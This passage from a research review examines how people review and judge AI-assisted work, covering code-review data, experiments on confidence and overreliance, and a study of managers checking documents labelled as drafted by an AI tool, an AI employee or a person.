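The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

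| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, so careful review did not collapse. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Pull requests that no person reviewed increased about ninefold. He and colleagues report that the load per reviewer doubled, which matches the growth in total pull requests per reviewer. The load rose by a factor of about 1.6 if we exclude pull requests that were handled by automation and count only those that a person reviewed.

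In the simple model of checking, reviewers' time became scarcer, so time for each careful check was harder to spare. An automated review may also have made them think errors were less likely. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Part of the change also came from policy, because the company began approving some pull requests automatically late in the period.

The available measures of quality did not show a sudden decline. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it slipped from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and they often fix the problem with a new pull request instead. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't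 tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is some evidence against a surge of obvious faults. None of these measures would detect code that works today but that nobody at the company understands.

Human reviewers also scrutinized AI-written code. After the target was announced, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time, though the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways they didn't measure. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools and had many new repositories, so other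 companies may see a smaller rise in output and less pressure on reviewers.

### Checks and reasons outside the record

The repository contains the same entry for any approval without comment, whether the reviewer ran the code herself and found nothing wrong, trusted the automated review, or had forty other requests waiting. The company would respond differently in each case. It could leave the first reviewer alone, test the automated reviewer on known faults in the second case, or give the third reviewer more time.

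The developer who submitted the code may also have tested it thoroughly first. Pull requests show the finished change, so they don't show whether she approved an agent's steps one by one, interrupted it or let it finish on its own. To find out how much checking took place, a company would need records of the coding session and the tests as well as the review.

Unrecorded checks make people look more careless than they are, but visible activity can also make them look more careful than they are. A reviewer might comment on a variable's name and miss a serious fault. In a chat, a user might ask the AI "are you sure?" and accept its reassurance, which would look like a challenge in the log even though she had checked nothing.

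Logs also rarely contain the user's reasons. One of Cheng and colleagues' donors said they asked AI to make decisions when they were under stress, and worked things out for themselves once it passed. Another said they asked because of self-doubt. Their requests could look identical, but the first person might only need the stress to ease, while the second might need evidence of how good their own judgement is.

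## Experiments on confidence: how well people judge AI-assisted work

Researchers can measure how well people judge their AI-assisted work by giving them questions with known answers, letting them use an AI and asking how well they think they did. Such a test can measure both sensitivity and bias (overall over- or underconfidence). Ruth and Omar had the same bias, but only Ruth had any sensitivity. AI could likewise affect sensitivity without affecting bias, or bias without affecting sensitivity.

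### A law school test with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, was open beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one prompt before answering. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

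People using ChatGPT got 12.98 problems right on average but estimated 16.50, an overestimate of about three and a half points. In an earlier study, 3,543 people who worked on the same problems without AI averaged 9.45. ChatGPT therefore seems to have raised scores by about three and a half points as well, though this compares separate studies rather than randomly assigned groups. ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.65, slightly more than the people using it.

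Participants overestimated ChatGPT as well. After the test, they thought it would have got 17.7 right on its own, about four more than it did. The answers vary too much for a 20-point scale, so some participants must have entered impossible numbers above 20, but two subgroups with a normal spread averaged 17.7 and 18.0. Someone who believes ChatGPT gets 18 out of 20 right, and mostly copies its answers, can reasonably expect a score near 18. Participants may therefore have overestimated their own scores partly because they misjudged the AI, not their own reasoning.

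Sensitivity was low, with average confidence at 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person is more confident in one of their right answers than in one of their wrong answers, each picked at random. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.62, and 36 of the 246 participants did no better than chance.

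To see what 0.62 means in practice, suppose that the finance manager has 20 answers, seven of them wrong, and time to check seven. If her confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width, she would find about 3.2 errors on average by checking the seven she is least sure of, compared with 2.45 by checking seven at random.

Fernandes and colleagues report that people with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. Their questionnaire covered technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI, but only technical understanding correlated with a larger overestimate. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. None of the three correlated with sensitivity. Participants rated their own literacy after the test, so the correlation may partly reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly.

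A second experiment with 452 people included a group without AI and reproduced the main pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, participants were promised extra pay for judging their performance accurately, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the pattern.

People may be just as poor at judging their answers to hard logic problems without AI, so an AUC of 0.62 with AI doesn't show that AI lowered it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared five conditions in an experiment with 704 people and detected no difference in AUC across them. Average AUC was 0.75 in the group without AI and 0.70 in the group with AI only. But these results exclude many people who got everything right or everything wrong, because AUC can't be calculated for them. The remaining data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement with AI only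 to a fall of about 0.14.

People in that experiment underestimated their score on the final test, whereas Fernandes and colleagues found overestimation. They underestimated it by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with it, where the largest possible error was six points. The difference between conditions was again not statistically significant. Using AI therefore does not always lead people to overestimate themselves, and whether it does may depend on the test and on when they make the estimate.

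### Confidence before and after taking advice

Fernandes and colleagues required all participants to consult ChatGPT, but people at work usually choose whether to use it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The AI acted as a consultant, and participants could request its advice, then use or ignore it. Everyone who asked saw the same prompt and the same ChatGPT answer, so skill at prompting made no difference. Before and after planning each event, participants rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI from 1 to 7.

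Participants asked for advice on 81% of events. Their confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves both predicted whether they asked, whereas in Chong and colleagues' chess study only self-confidence predicted reliance. For someone with an even chance of asking, one standard deviation more confidence in the AI would raise that chance to about 84%, and one standard deviation more self-confidence would lower it to about 16%. When participants did ask, they often kept most of the advice. More than half of their plans scored above 80% on a measure of textual similarity to it.

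Afterwards, people who asked for advice were more confident in the AI than before, while those who declined it were more confident in themselves. The advice may not have caused either change, since people who ask for help may differ from those who don't. So in a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice on two of the four events or on none.

Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised their confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Among people who began with average self-confidence, those with and without advice ended up equally self-confident. Those who began one standard deviation below average ended about a tenth of a standard deviation higher with advice than without it, and those who began one standard deviation above average ended about a tenth lower.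 The advice seems to have narrowed the differences in people's self-confidence, but this effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.042) and had disappeared by the last event, which everyone planned alone.

Both studies can show whether more confident people made better plans, which is closer to measuring sensitivity than bias. They can't measure bias, because a confidence rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular quality of plan. ChatGPT scored each plan by counting how many steps from a model answer it contained. In the first study, people who asked for advice produced plans with 55% of the steps, compared with 27% for people who declined. Among those who asked, the more confident had slightly less complete plans, perhaps because they cut more from the long, detailed advice. In the randomised study, more confident people made more complete plans, and advice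 did not detectably weaken this relationship. The first study's result may therefore reflect who chose to ask for advice rather than an effect of the advice.

Colombatto and colleagues also removed an important step from the AI's advice in the first study, and three steps in the second. When people were randomly assigned to receive the advice or plan alone, those who received it included 18% of the removed steps, and those who planned alone included 25%. Colombatto and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't check the advice thoroughly. The effect is real but small, and most people who planned alone also left out those steps.

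### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

A missing step is easier to overlook than a wrong answer, which the reader can see. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied wrong answers in three experiments with 1,372 people. They used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. For example, a notebook and a pen cost £11 together, and the notebook costs £10 more than the pen. Many people would say that the pen costs £1, but it costs 50p.

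Participants with AI access could consult GPT-4o inside the survey as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people had no AI and 238 had access to it. In the third, everyone had access to AI on all but one puzzle. Some participants in that experiment also received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right.

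| Share of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The AI columns include puzzles on which people never opened the chat. In the first experiment, they opened it a little over half the time. When they did, they followed the AI's answer in 93% of cases when it was right and 80% when it was wrong. The AI was available as a consultant, but people in effect treated its answers as the ground truth. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

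The 80% figure is too high as a measure of how often the AI misled people. Without AI, people got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many of them presumably gave the same tempting answer as the AI. Shaw and Nave didn't record what participants would have answered before consulting the AI, so some who followed its wrong answer may have given that answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

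People were more overconfident when they had access to AI. Average confidence was 65.3% without AI and 77.0% with it. The AI was wrong about half the time, so people with access got roughly 51% of the puzzles right. They overestimated their accuracy by about 26 percentage points, compared with 20 for people working alone, so most of their overconfidence would probably have been there without the AI.

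The third experiment asked for confidence after every answer, which makes it possible to measure sensitivity. Accuracy was 74% when the AI was right and 38% when it was wrong, but confidence was about the same in both cases. People still had some sense of which of their answers to doubt. Ten more points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to a 55% chance.

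Trust also predicted behaviour here. In the first experiment, one standard deviation more trust in AI went with about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. Pyae's survey and Lee and colleagues' measure of overall trust had shown no such link with checking or critical thinking, but those surveys relied on people's own reports, while Shaw and Nave recorded what people did. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so using the AI may also have influenced the trust ratings.

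### Professionals judging longer pieces of work

Shaw and Nave's findings come from trick puzzles, which managers seldom have to solve. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the business school where the two work, still presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. Studies of professional work measure confidence less precisely.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists in person at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to do a task from a real hiring process. They used GitHub Copilot in agent mode, which can write and run code by itself, so they acted as its manager.

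The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information. Unless participants intervened, the agent tended to build the substitute from the same columns it then used for the prediction. The finance manager would face the same problem if an AI defined "late payers" as customers who had received three reminders, then reported that reminders predict late payment with over 90% accuracy. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

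People who had trusted AI more before the task tended to be more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not rate their work detectably higher. With 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest link between trust and quality. The more trusting participants also tended to have more data-science expertise, which may have given some of them good reason to be confident. Because each person rated only one piece of work, the study can't measure sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence distinguishes their better work from their worse. The ratings also can't be converted into a percentage of over- or underconfidence. The study does suggest that people's confidence in AI-assisted work may reflect their opinion of AI more than the quality of the work.

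Professionals can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with experienced open-source developers. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their work took about 20% longer with it.

That is a bias in judging speed. It doesn't show whether developers could tell which tasks AI helped with, which would be a form of sensitivity and more useful for deciding when to use it. The trial tested the tools of 2025, so it is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed. It is still a reason for caution about surveys that ask workers to compare their effort with and without AI, as Lee and colleagues' did.

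### Do people who judge themselves well gain more from AI?

In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, sensitivity had almost no correlation (0.03) with the score people achieved with ChatGPT. In principle, people with higher sensitivity should score higher, just as Ruth could find all her errors with only three checks.

One ordinary explanation for this is that twenty answers give only a rough measure of one person's sensitivity, which weakens any correlation. Another is that doubt helps only if a person can act on it. A participant who suspected a wrong answer could think again or ask ChatGPT again, but she had no equivalent of the company's ledger. The researchers also measured sensitivity while people were using AI, so the figure reflects both a person's skill at judging herself and the kind of answers ChatGPT happened to give her. Separating the two would require measuring the skill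 without AI first, then giving AI to a random half of the participants and comparing their gains.

Some people in Shaw and Nave's experiments were better at resisting the AI's errors, but not necessarily because of metacognition. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, had about a quarter of the odds of following a wrong answer. They may have been able to solve the puzzle themselves. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the AI was wrong, mainly because they consulted it less. Once they had consulted it, they weren't detectably less likely than others to follow it.

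The effects of pay and feedback are better evidence that monitoring can matter. In the third experiment, people given both rejected 42% of wrong AI answers, up from 20%, and followed right answers slightly more often. If they had simply become more suspicious of the AI, they would have rejected more right answers too. But they also did much better on the puzzles without AI, so part of the improvement came from trying harder. They still did worse when the AI was wrong than when they had no AI.

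In Ma and colleagues' study, expertise helped people understand what they had made. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants about their own work, such as how their model defined leaving and which data it used. The eight participants with more data-science experience averaged 51% on these questions, and the others averaged 22%. Two of these eight realised that their model was circular, while none of the less experienced participants did. But three of the eight scored zero, including one who had given the work to several agents and ran out of time before he could review it.

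Participants who understood their work well also completed less of it, averaging 30% of the required output compared with 76% for the rest. An employer who counted finished reports would think the second group had benefited more from AI. Two novices handed in complete work but scored zero on understanding, so they would have struggled to defend or correct it later.

### Do short tests with planted errors exaggerate the problem?

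Shaw and Nave's AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than people would expect from a system they use for simple sums. Participants didn't know this at the start, so following the AI may have been a reasonable policy, though it was poorly suited to such an unreliable system. If the AI had made fewer mistakes in the first experiment, and people's confidence and behaviour had stayed the same, their average accuracy would have been closer to the 71.0% they achieved when the AI was right.

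| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 69.0% | 77.0% | 8.0 points |
| 20% | 63.1% | 77.0% | 13.9 points |
| 50%, roughly as in the experiment | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
| No AI | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |

If their confidence had stayed the same, the same people using an AI that was wrong 5% of the time would have been less overconfident than people without AI. They would have been more overconfident than people without AI only if the AI were wrong more than about a third of the time. Constant confidence is a simplifying assumption, but within the experiment, people who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI weren't detectably less confident.

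A similar point applies to the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, who planted no errors in ChatGPT's answers. The model, GPT-4o, got about two-thirds of the problems right. If a newer model got 19 out of 20, someone who copied its answers and estimated a score of 16.5 would be underestimating. The size of the bias in any of these experiments therefore depends as much on the AI and the difficulty of the questions as on the people.

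Better AI would not improve sensitivity in the same way. A manager whose AI is right 95% of the time could be 95% confident in every answer and still be in Omar's position. Making errors rarer doesn't give people a new way to tell them from right answers. It may even make people less watchful, as Bainbridge expected of operators whose machines rarely fail.

Planted errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. Shaw and Nave chose tempting mistakes, which are harder to catch than, say, a total that is ten times too large. But their puzzles were only a sentence or two long, and anyone could check an answer with simple arithmetic, whereas finding the error in the cleaning contract required comparing clauses eleven pages apart.

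Real work often allows more time and better ways to check. People in the laboratory tests had no records or colleagues to consult, so the tests measured how well people judge an answer just by thinking about it. Applicants who did Ma and colleagues' task for the actual job had several days instead of half an hour. With another evening, some participants might have noticed that the model was circular, though the less experienced ones would first have had to know that such a fault was possible.

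## An experiment on labels: managers reviewing work by an AI tool, an AI employee or a person

In January 2026, HR and finance managers all reviewed the same documents, which contained planted errors. Some managers read that the drafter was an AI tool, others that it was an AI employee, and others that it was a person. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found that, on average, calling the AI an employee made no statistically significant difference to any of their main outcomes, including how well managers found the errors. The label did seem to matter at companies that already list AI agents on their organisation charts, and the press coverage is based on that smaller group.

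Emma Wiles is a business professor at Boston University, and her three co-authors work at BCG's research institute. Two of them, Bedard and Kropp, also wrote the article on "brain fry". The four marked their paper, dated March 2026, as preliminary. Its main figures also appear in the public abstract of Wiles's April talk at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026). According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, a version with a new subtitle followed in July.

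### One set of documents, three supposed authors

Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 private-sector managers, directors and executives. Of these, 31% said their leadership presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the respondents returned for the experiment, and the analysis included the 813 who passed an attention check.

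Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many of five documents as possible. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The finance managers read one of these introductions:

- **AI tool:** the manager had used a generative AI tool to draft the budgets, and had only recently started using it.
- **AI employee:** ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. It had reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
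- **Human employee:** Alex, a recent hire from a similar job elsewhere, had drafted them. Alex had also reported to the manager for six months and appeared on the chart.

The introductions differ in more than a job title. The manager using the tool is the author of the budgets and new to the software, while the manager working with ALEX-3 is supervising someone else's work after six months of experience with it. She might check the tool's budgets more carefully because she supposedly wrote them, or because she doesn't know the tool yet. To isolate the effect of the word "employee", the experiment would have needed another group who read that the department had used an AI tool called ALEX-3 for six months and that it had drafted the budgets.

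When Wiles and colleagues asked managers afterwards who had drafted the documents, about 89% of the AI-employee group and 76% of the tool group answered correctly. The lack of an average effect is therefore unlikely to be due to managers overlooking ALEX-3, although the confusion in the tool group could have made a difference between the groups harder to detect.

### How the experiment scored a review

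A reviewer can miss real errors or flag passages that are fine. The F1 score combines the two. Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and the finance manager flags 12 passages, of which eight are errors. Her recall, the share of errors she caught, is 8/20, or 40%. Her precision, the share of her flags that were right, is 8/12, or 67%. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.40 / (0.67 + 0.40) ≈ 0.50

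A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but very low precision, so she couldn't get a high score. The tool group averaged 0.48, with a recall of 41%. Even managers who reviewed such documents for a living missed more than half of the errors in the time they had.

Wiles and colleagues then asked whether the managers wanted someone else to also review the documents. When saying yes carried no penalty, 97% of the tool group said yes. In a second version, a manager who said yes gained three reward tickets if she had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Saying no left her tickets unchanged. In this version, only 46% of the tool group said yes.

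This second choice is a bet on the manager's own performance. If she thinks there is a chance *q* that she caught fewer than half of the errors, saying yes gains her 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) tickets on average, which is positive whenever *q* is above one half. Wiles and colleagues interpret a request mainly as a decision to add another layer of oversight. The choice also measures metacognitive monitoring, since a manager can choose well only if she has some idea of how well she did.

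### The average and the subgroup

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect of the AI-employee label on F1 runs from about −0.04 to +0.03, which rules out a large average effect in either direction. The estimate for paid requests for review is less precise, with an interval from −6 to +11 points. The label also had no detectable average effect on managers' confidence in signing off the documents or on their wish to adopt AI.

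The picture changes when the managers are divided by whether their company lists AI agents on its charts.

| Effect of the AI-employee label, compared with the tool label | All managers | No AI agents on charts | AI agents on charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.004 | +0.015 | −0.069 |
| Paid requests for review | +2.6 points | −3.1 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −1.7 points | +0.5 points | −9.3 points |
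| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 points | +1.7 points | +8.4 points |

For managers at companies with such charts, F1 fell by 0.069 from 0.44, or about 16%, and requests for review rose from 50% to 72%. The average effect on F1 is still near zero because these managers are a minority and the estimate for everyone else is slightly positive (0.77 × 0.015 − 0.23 × 0.069 ≈ −0.004).

The fall in F1 is modest in practice. If a manager flags 12 passages in documents with 20 errors, catching seven errors gives an F1 of 0.44 and catching six gives 0.38. The label therefore led these managers to miss roughly one more error in twenty.

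Under the AI-employee label, managers' recall fell by 7 points from 37% under the tool label, and their precision fell by 8 points from 70%. With 20 errors, those averages imply about eleven flags under the tool label and about ten under the AI-employee label, with slightly more false alarms among the ten. That would suggest that managers judged the passages less well and didn't simply look less, though the precision estimate is uncertain and the paper reports no measure of how long or how closely they read.

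The extra requests for review may even have been sensible. In this subgroup, the AI-employee label raised the share of managers whose choice matched their actual performance by about 17 percentage points. But the label may not have improved their self-knowledge. When most people have caught fewer than half of the errors, those who ask for help more often will make the right choice more often, even if they have no idea how well they did. To measure sensitivity, researchers would need to know whether the managers who asked for review had done worse than those who didn't.

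### Comparing the AI employee with a human one

Wiles and colleagues included the human employee, Alex, to test whether managers check any subordinate's work less carefully than their own. Across the full sample, managers found errors in Alex's documents about as well as in the tool's, with a difference in F1 of 0.001. At companies with AI agents on their org charts, the estimates for Alex go in the opposite direction from those for ALEX-3. F1 was 0.052 higher for Alex than for the tool, and requests for review were 14 points lower.

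Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat an AI employee as neither a tool nor a human subordinate. The estimates fit that conclusion, but the formal comparison adds less support than it seems to, because it is the same regression with the human-employee group as the baseline. Since that regression assumes that Alex's label has the same effect at every company, changing the baseline leaves the key results identical, including the −0.084 difference in F1 effects between the two kinds of company. A stricter test would let the effects of both labels vary by company in one regression, then check whether they vary differently.

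### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues attribute the subgroup's results to how responsible managers feel for the work. A manager who uses a tool treats the output as her own work and expects to answer for it. If she believes an employee produced it, she is supervising, and the mistakes seem at least partly the employee's. HCAMag quotes Wiles's comparison with a person who starts calling her spreadsheet Steve and might eventually be convinced that Steve made her mistake.

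When some of that blame falls on a human employee, the company can retrain him, withhold a bonus or dismiss him, but an AI system has no pay or career to lose. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap that results when people see the AI as responsible although only people and organisations can be held to account. One manager they interviewed said of an AI's mistake that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that staff at another company discuss why Kevin, an AI agent, made a mistake.

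After the review, managers divided accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and their organisation's leaders. At companies with AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who had read about an AI tool assigned 51% to themselves and 19% to the AI. Managers at other companies assigned about 12% to an AI tool. When the AI was called an employee, managers at companies with AI agents on their charts assigned about 42% to themselves and 27% to the AI.

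In the simple model of when checking is worthwhile, a manager who expects to bear less of the loss has less reason to check. The experiment doesn't show that this is why the managers found fewer errors. They assigned responsibility after the review, so those who thought they had done badly may have preferred to blame the AI. The question, "Who do you hold accountable for these documents?", is also ambiguous, because a manager could name ALEX-3 as the source of the mistakes and still accept that she has to answer for them.

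Blame can also fall on people who had little say in a decision. Lee (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management whose AI systems acted as assistants, as arbiters that made consequential decisions, or as managers that directed work. Some had to explain an arbiter's decisions to the people affected. Lee uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where workers remain responsible for outcomes after authority has moved to the AI. By contrast, the managers reviewing ALEX-3's work had full authority to correct it but felt less responsible for the result.

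Wiles and colleagues therefore studied users only in the role of manager. None of their groups took orders from an AI, asked one for advice or treated its answers as ground truth.

### How far the subgroup can be trusted

The paper doesn't give the size of the subgroup. If 23% of the 813 managers came from companies with AI agents on their charts, as in the survey, the subgroup had about 187 managers, or 62 for each label. The 22-point rise in requests for review would then amount to about 14 managers. The F1 comparison includes even fewer managers, because 100 of the 813 have no F1 score.

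The paper's graphs show 90% confidence intervals, which are about 16% narrower than the more usual 95% intervals. At 95%, these are the intervals for how much the label's effect differed between the two kinds of company:

| Outcome | Difference in the label's effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.084 | −0.160 to −0.008 |
| Paid requests for review | +25 points | +8 to +42 |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −10 points | −20 to +0.4 |
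| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +7 points | −0.7 to +14 |

The result for review requests is the strongest and would remain significant after a standard correction for testing four outcomes, but the result for F1 would not. Neither result for responsibility reaches the usual 5% level even without a correction, so the evidence is weakest for the shift in blame that is supposed to explain the other effects. Significant estimates from small subgroups also tend to be larger than the true effect.

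Wiles and colleagues randomly assigned the labels, but not which companies put AI agents on their org charts. Even if the label does have a different effect at companies that put them there, the chart may not be the reason. Managers at those companies were more likely to have an employer with over 10,000 employees (31% compared with 17%) and to be middle managers rather than directors or executives.

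They were also more likely than other managers to say that their organisation framed AI as a teammate (51% compared with 24%), that it framed AI as a tool (76% compared with 56%), and that it discouraged the use of AI (18% compared with 9%). This combination is surprising. Large companies may well send mixed messages, but some of these managers may simply tend to agree with survey statements, which would partly explain why they were in the subgroup.

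Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size could explain the result, and none reproduced the whole pattern. Part of it appeared at companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, where the label moved about 5.5 points of responsibility onto the AI without affecting F1. They tested each trait separately, in place of the chart question. A stronger check would include the chart question and the other traits together, along with the manager's rank, which they did not examine.

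It also matters whether they had planned to compare these companies before they saw the results. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the experiment's entry in a public registry of trials, dates from early January 2026. It lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as the main outcomes, with an expected sample of about 790. The public fields mention neither organisation charts nor the division of responsibility. Both could be in the analysis plan, which is not public, so readers can't tell from the entry whether the comparison was planned.

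Some evidence suggests that the comparison was planned in advance. The chart question was in the first survey, before any manager saw a label, and the paper justifies the split on the theory that a job title should change behaviour only where people take it seriously. That is plausible, but a reader could also think of a reason for an effect limited to small companies or to people who rarely use AI. A new experiment with several hundred managers from companies with such charts, and with the comparison announced publicly beforehand, would be much more convincing.

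### What the press reported

Much of the coverage left out that the result came from a subgroup of managers. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard and others, states that in a study of more than 1,200 managers, managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026), about coverage in the Wall Street Journal, and O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), in MIT Technology Review, repeat the figure. A reader would reasonably conclude that the label made managers in general worse at finding errors, but the average effect was close to zero.

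The 18% figure doesn't appear in the March paper, which reports a 16% fall in F1 for the subgroup. The closest match is the 19% fall in the subgroup's recall (a drop of 0.071 from 0.37). Recall is the better basis for a claim about the number of errors caught, because F1 also depends on false alarms. The 18% may come from a later analysis.

Some accounts kept the qualification. Krass, writing for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, says the differences were generally insignificant before turning to the subgroup, and HCAMag notes that the label barely mattered for most managers. The State of Brand also limits the harmful effects to companies with AI agents on their org charts. But Krass describes the 16% as a drop in "monitoring intensity", although the experiment measured accuracy, not effort.

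Other reports present correlations as effects of the label. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that the AI-employee group was 7% more worried about AI replacing their roles and had 10% less trust in how AI would be used at work. In the March paper, however, the label had no detectable effect on job insecurity. The differences in worry and trust come from the first survey, where managers whose leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate reported more worry and less trust. Those managers may have been reacting to layoffs or to other plans for AI. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues likewise say on a web page that the randomised experiment found that humanising AI can "erode professional identity and trust".

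The advice that followed was more moderate than the headlines. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies could still name their AI systems and put them on the chart, provided they managed the effects on their staff. Wiles and colleagues recommend giving every agent a human owner responsible for its work and setting minimum standards for review. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, but also wants clear limits on what they do, regular evaluation and people who remain responsible for oversight. A company could follow most of both recommendations by listing ALEX-3 on the chart with the finance manager named as its owner. The experiment had no group with a named owner, so it can't show whether that would have helped managers find more errors.

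## Other experiments on role descriptions and users' mental models

Wiles and colleagues found almost no average effect of calling an AI an employee, but they tested the label on only one kind of task. Other researchers have called an AI a teammate, presented it as a companion, listed its supposed values or explained how it works. Some asked only what people thought of the AI, while others also recorded what people did with its output, which is better evidence of whether a description changes how much people rely on the AI.

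### Calling an AI a teammate

Google and Asana have both introduced AI "teammates". *What's in a Name?* (2026), by Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, examines how this word affects people's opinion of an AI. It focuses on mind perception, the extent to which people attribute mental states to something. The two parts of mind perception are agency, which includes planning and pursuing goals, and conscious experience, which includes emotions and sensations.

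The researchers first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Employees who saw the AI as a teammate tended to attribute more of a mind to it, and employees who perceived more agency in it also found it more useful. The employees chose how to view the AI, so the survey can't show whether attributing a mind to it led them to see it as a teammate or the reverse.

In one of the two experiments that followed, Harris-Watson and colleagues asked 505 undergraduates to imagine that a new AI technology was joining their team. Half read that it was a tool and half that it was a teammate, and nobody used an AI. The teammate label led people to perceive more agency and more conscious experience in the AI. People who perceived more agency rated the AI as more useful, so the label indirectly raised ratings of usefulness by 0.10 points. But among people who perceived the same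 amount of mind in the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated it 0.27 points less useful, and their intention to interact with it was 0.35 points lower. These opposing effects largely offset each other, and the groups did not differ detectably overall on two of the three ratings of acceptance.

The paper suggests that the label "teammate" may do hidden harm, such as making people fear for their jobs. Another explanation is possible because the researchers randomly assigned the label but not how much of a mind people perceived in the AI. People who see a mind in a "tool" may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Comparing them with people who see the same amount of mind in a "teammate" could make the "teammate" label look harmful even if it isn't.

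The experiment also measured trust on a seven-point scale. The teammate label led people to see the AI as having more agency, which raised their belief that it was dependable by 0.15 points. It also led them to see the AI as having more conscious experience, which raised their sense that it cared about them by 0.13 points. The teammate group may not have trusted the AI more overall, though, because the label could also have lowered trust in other ways and cancelled these gains, as happened with usefulness.

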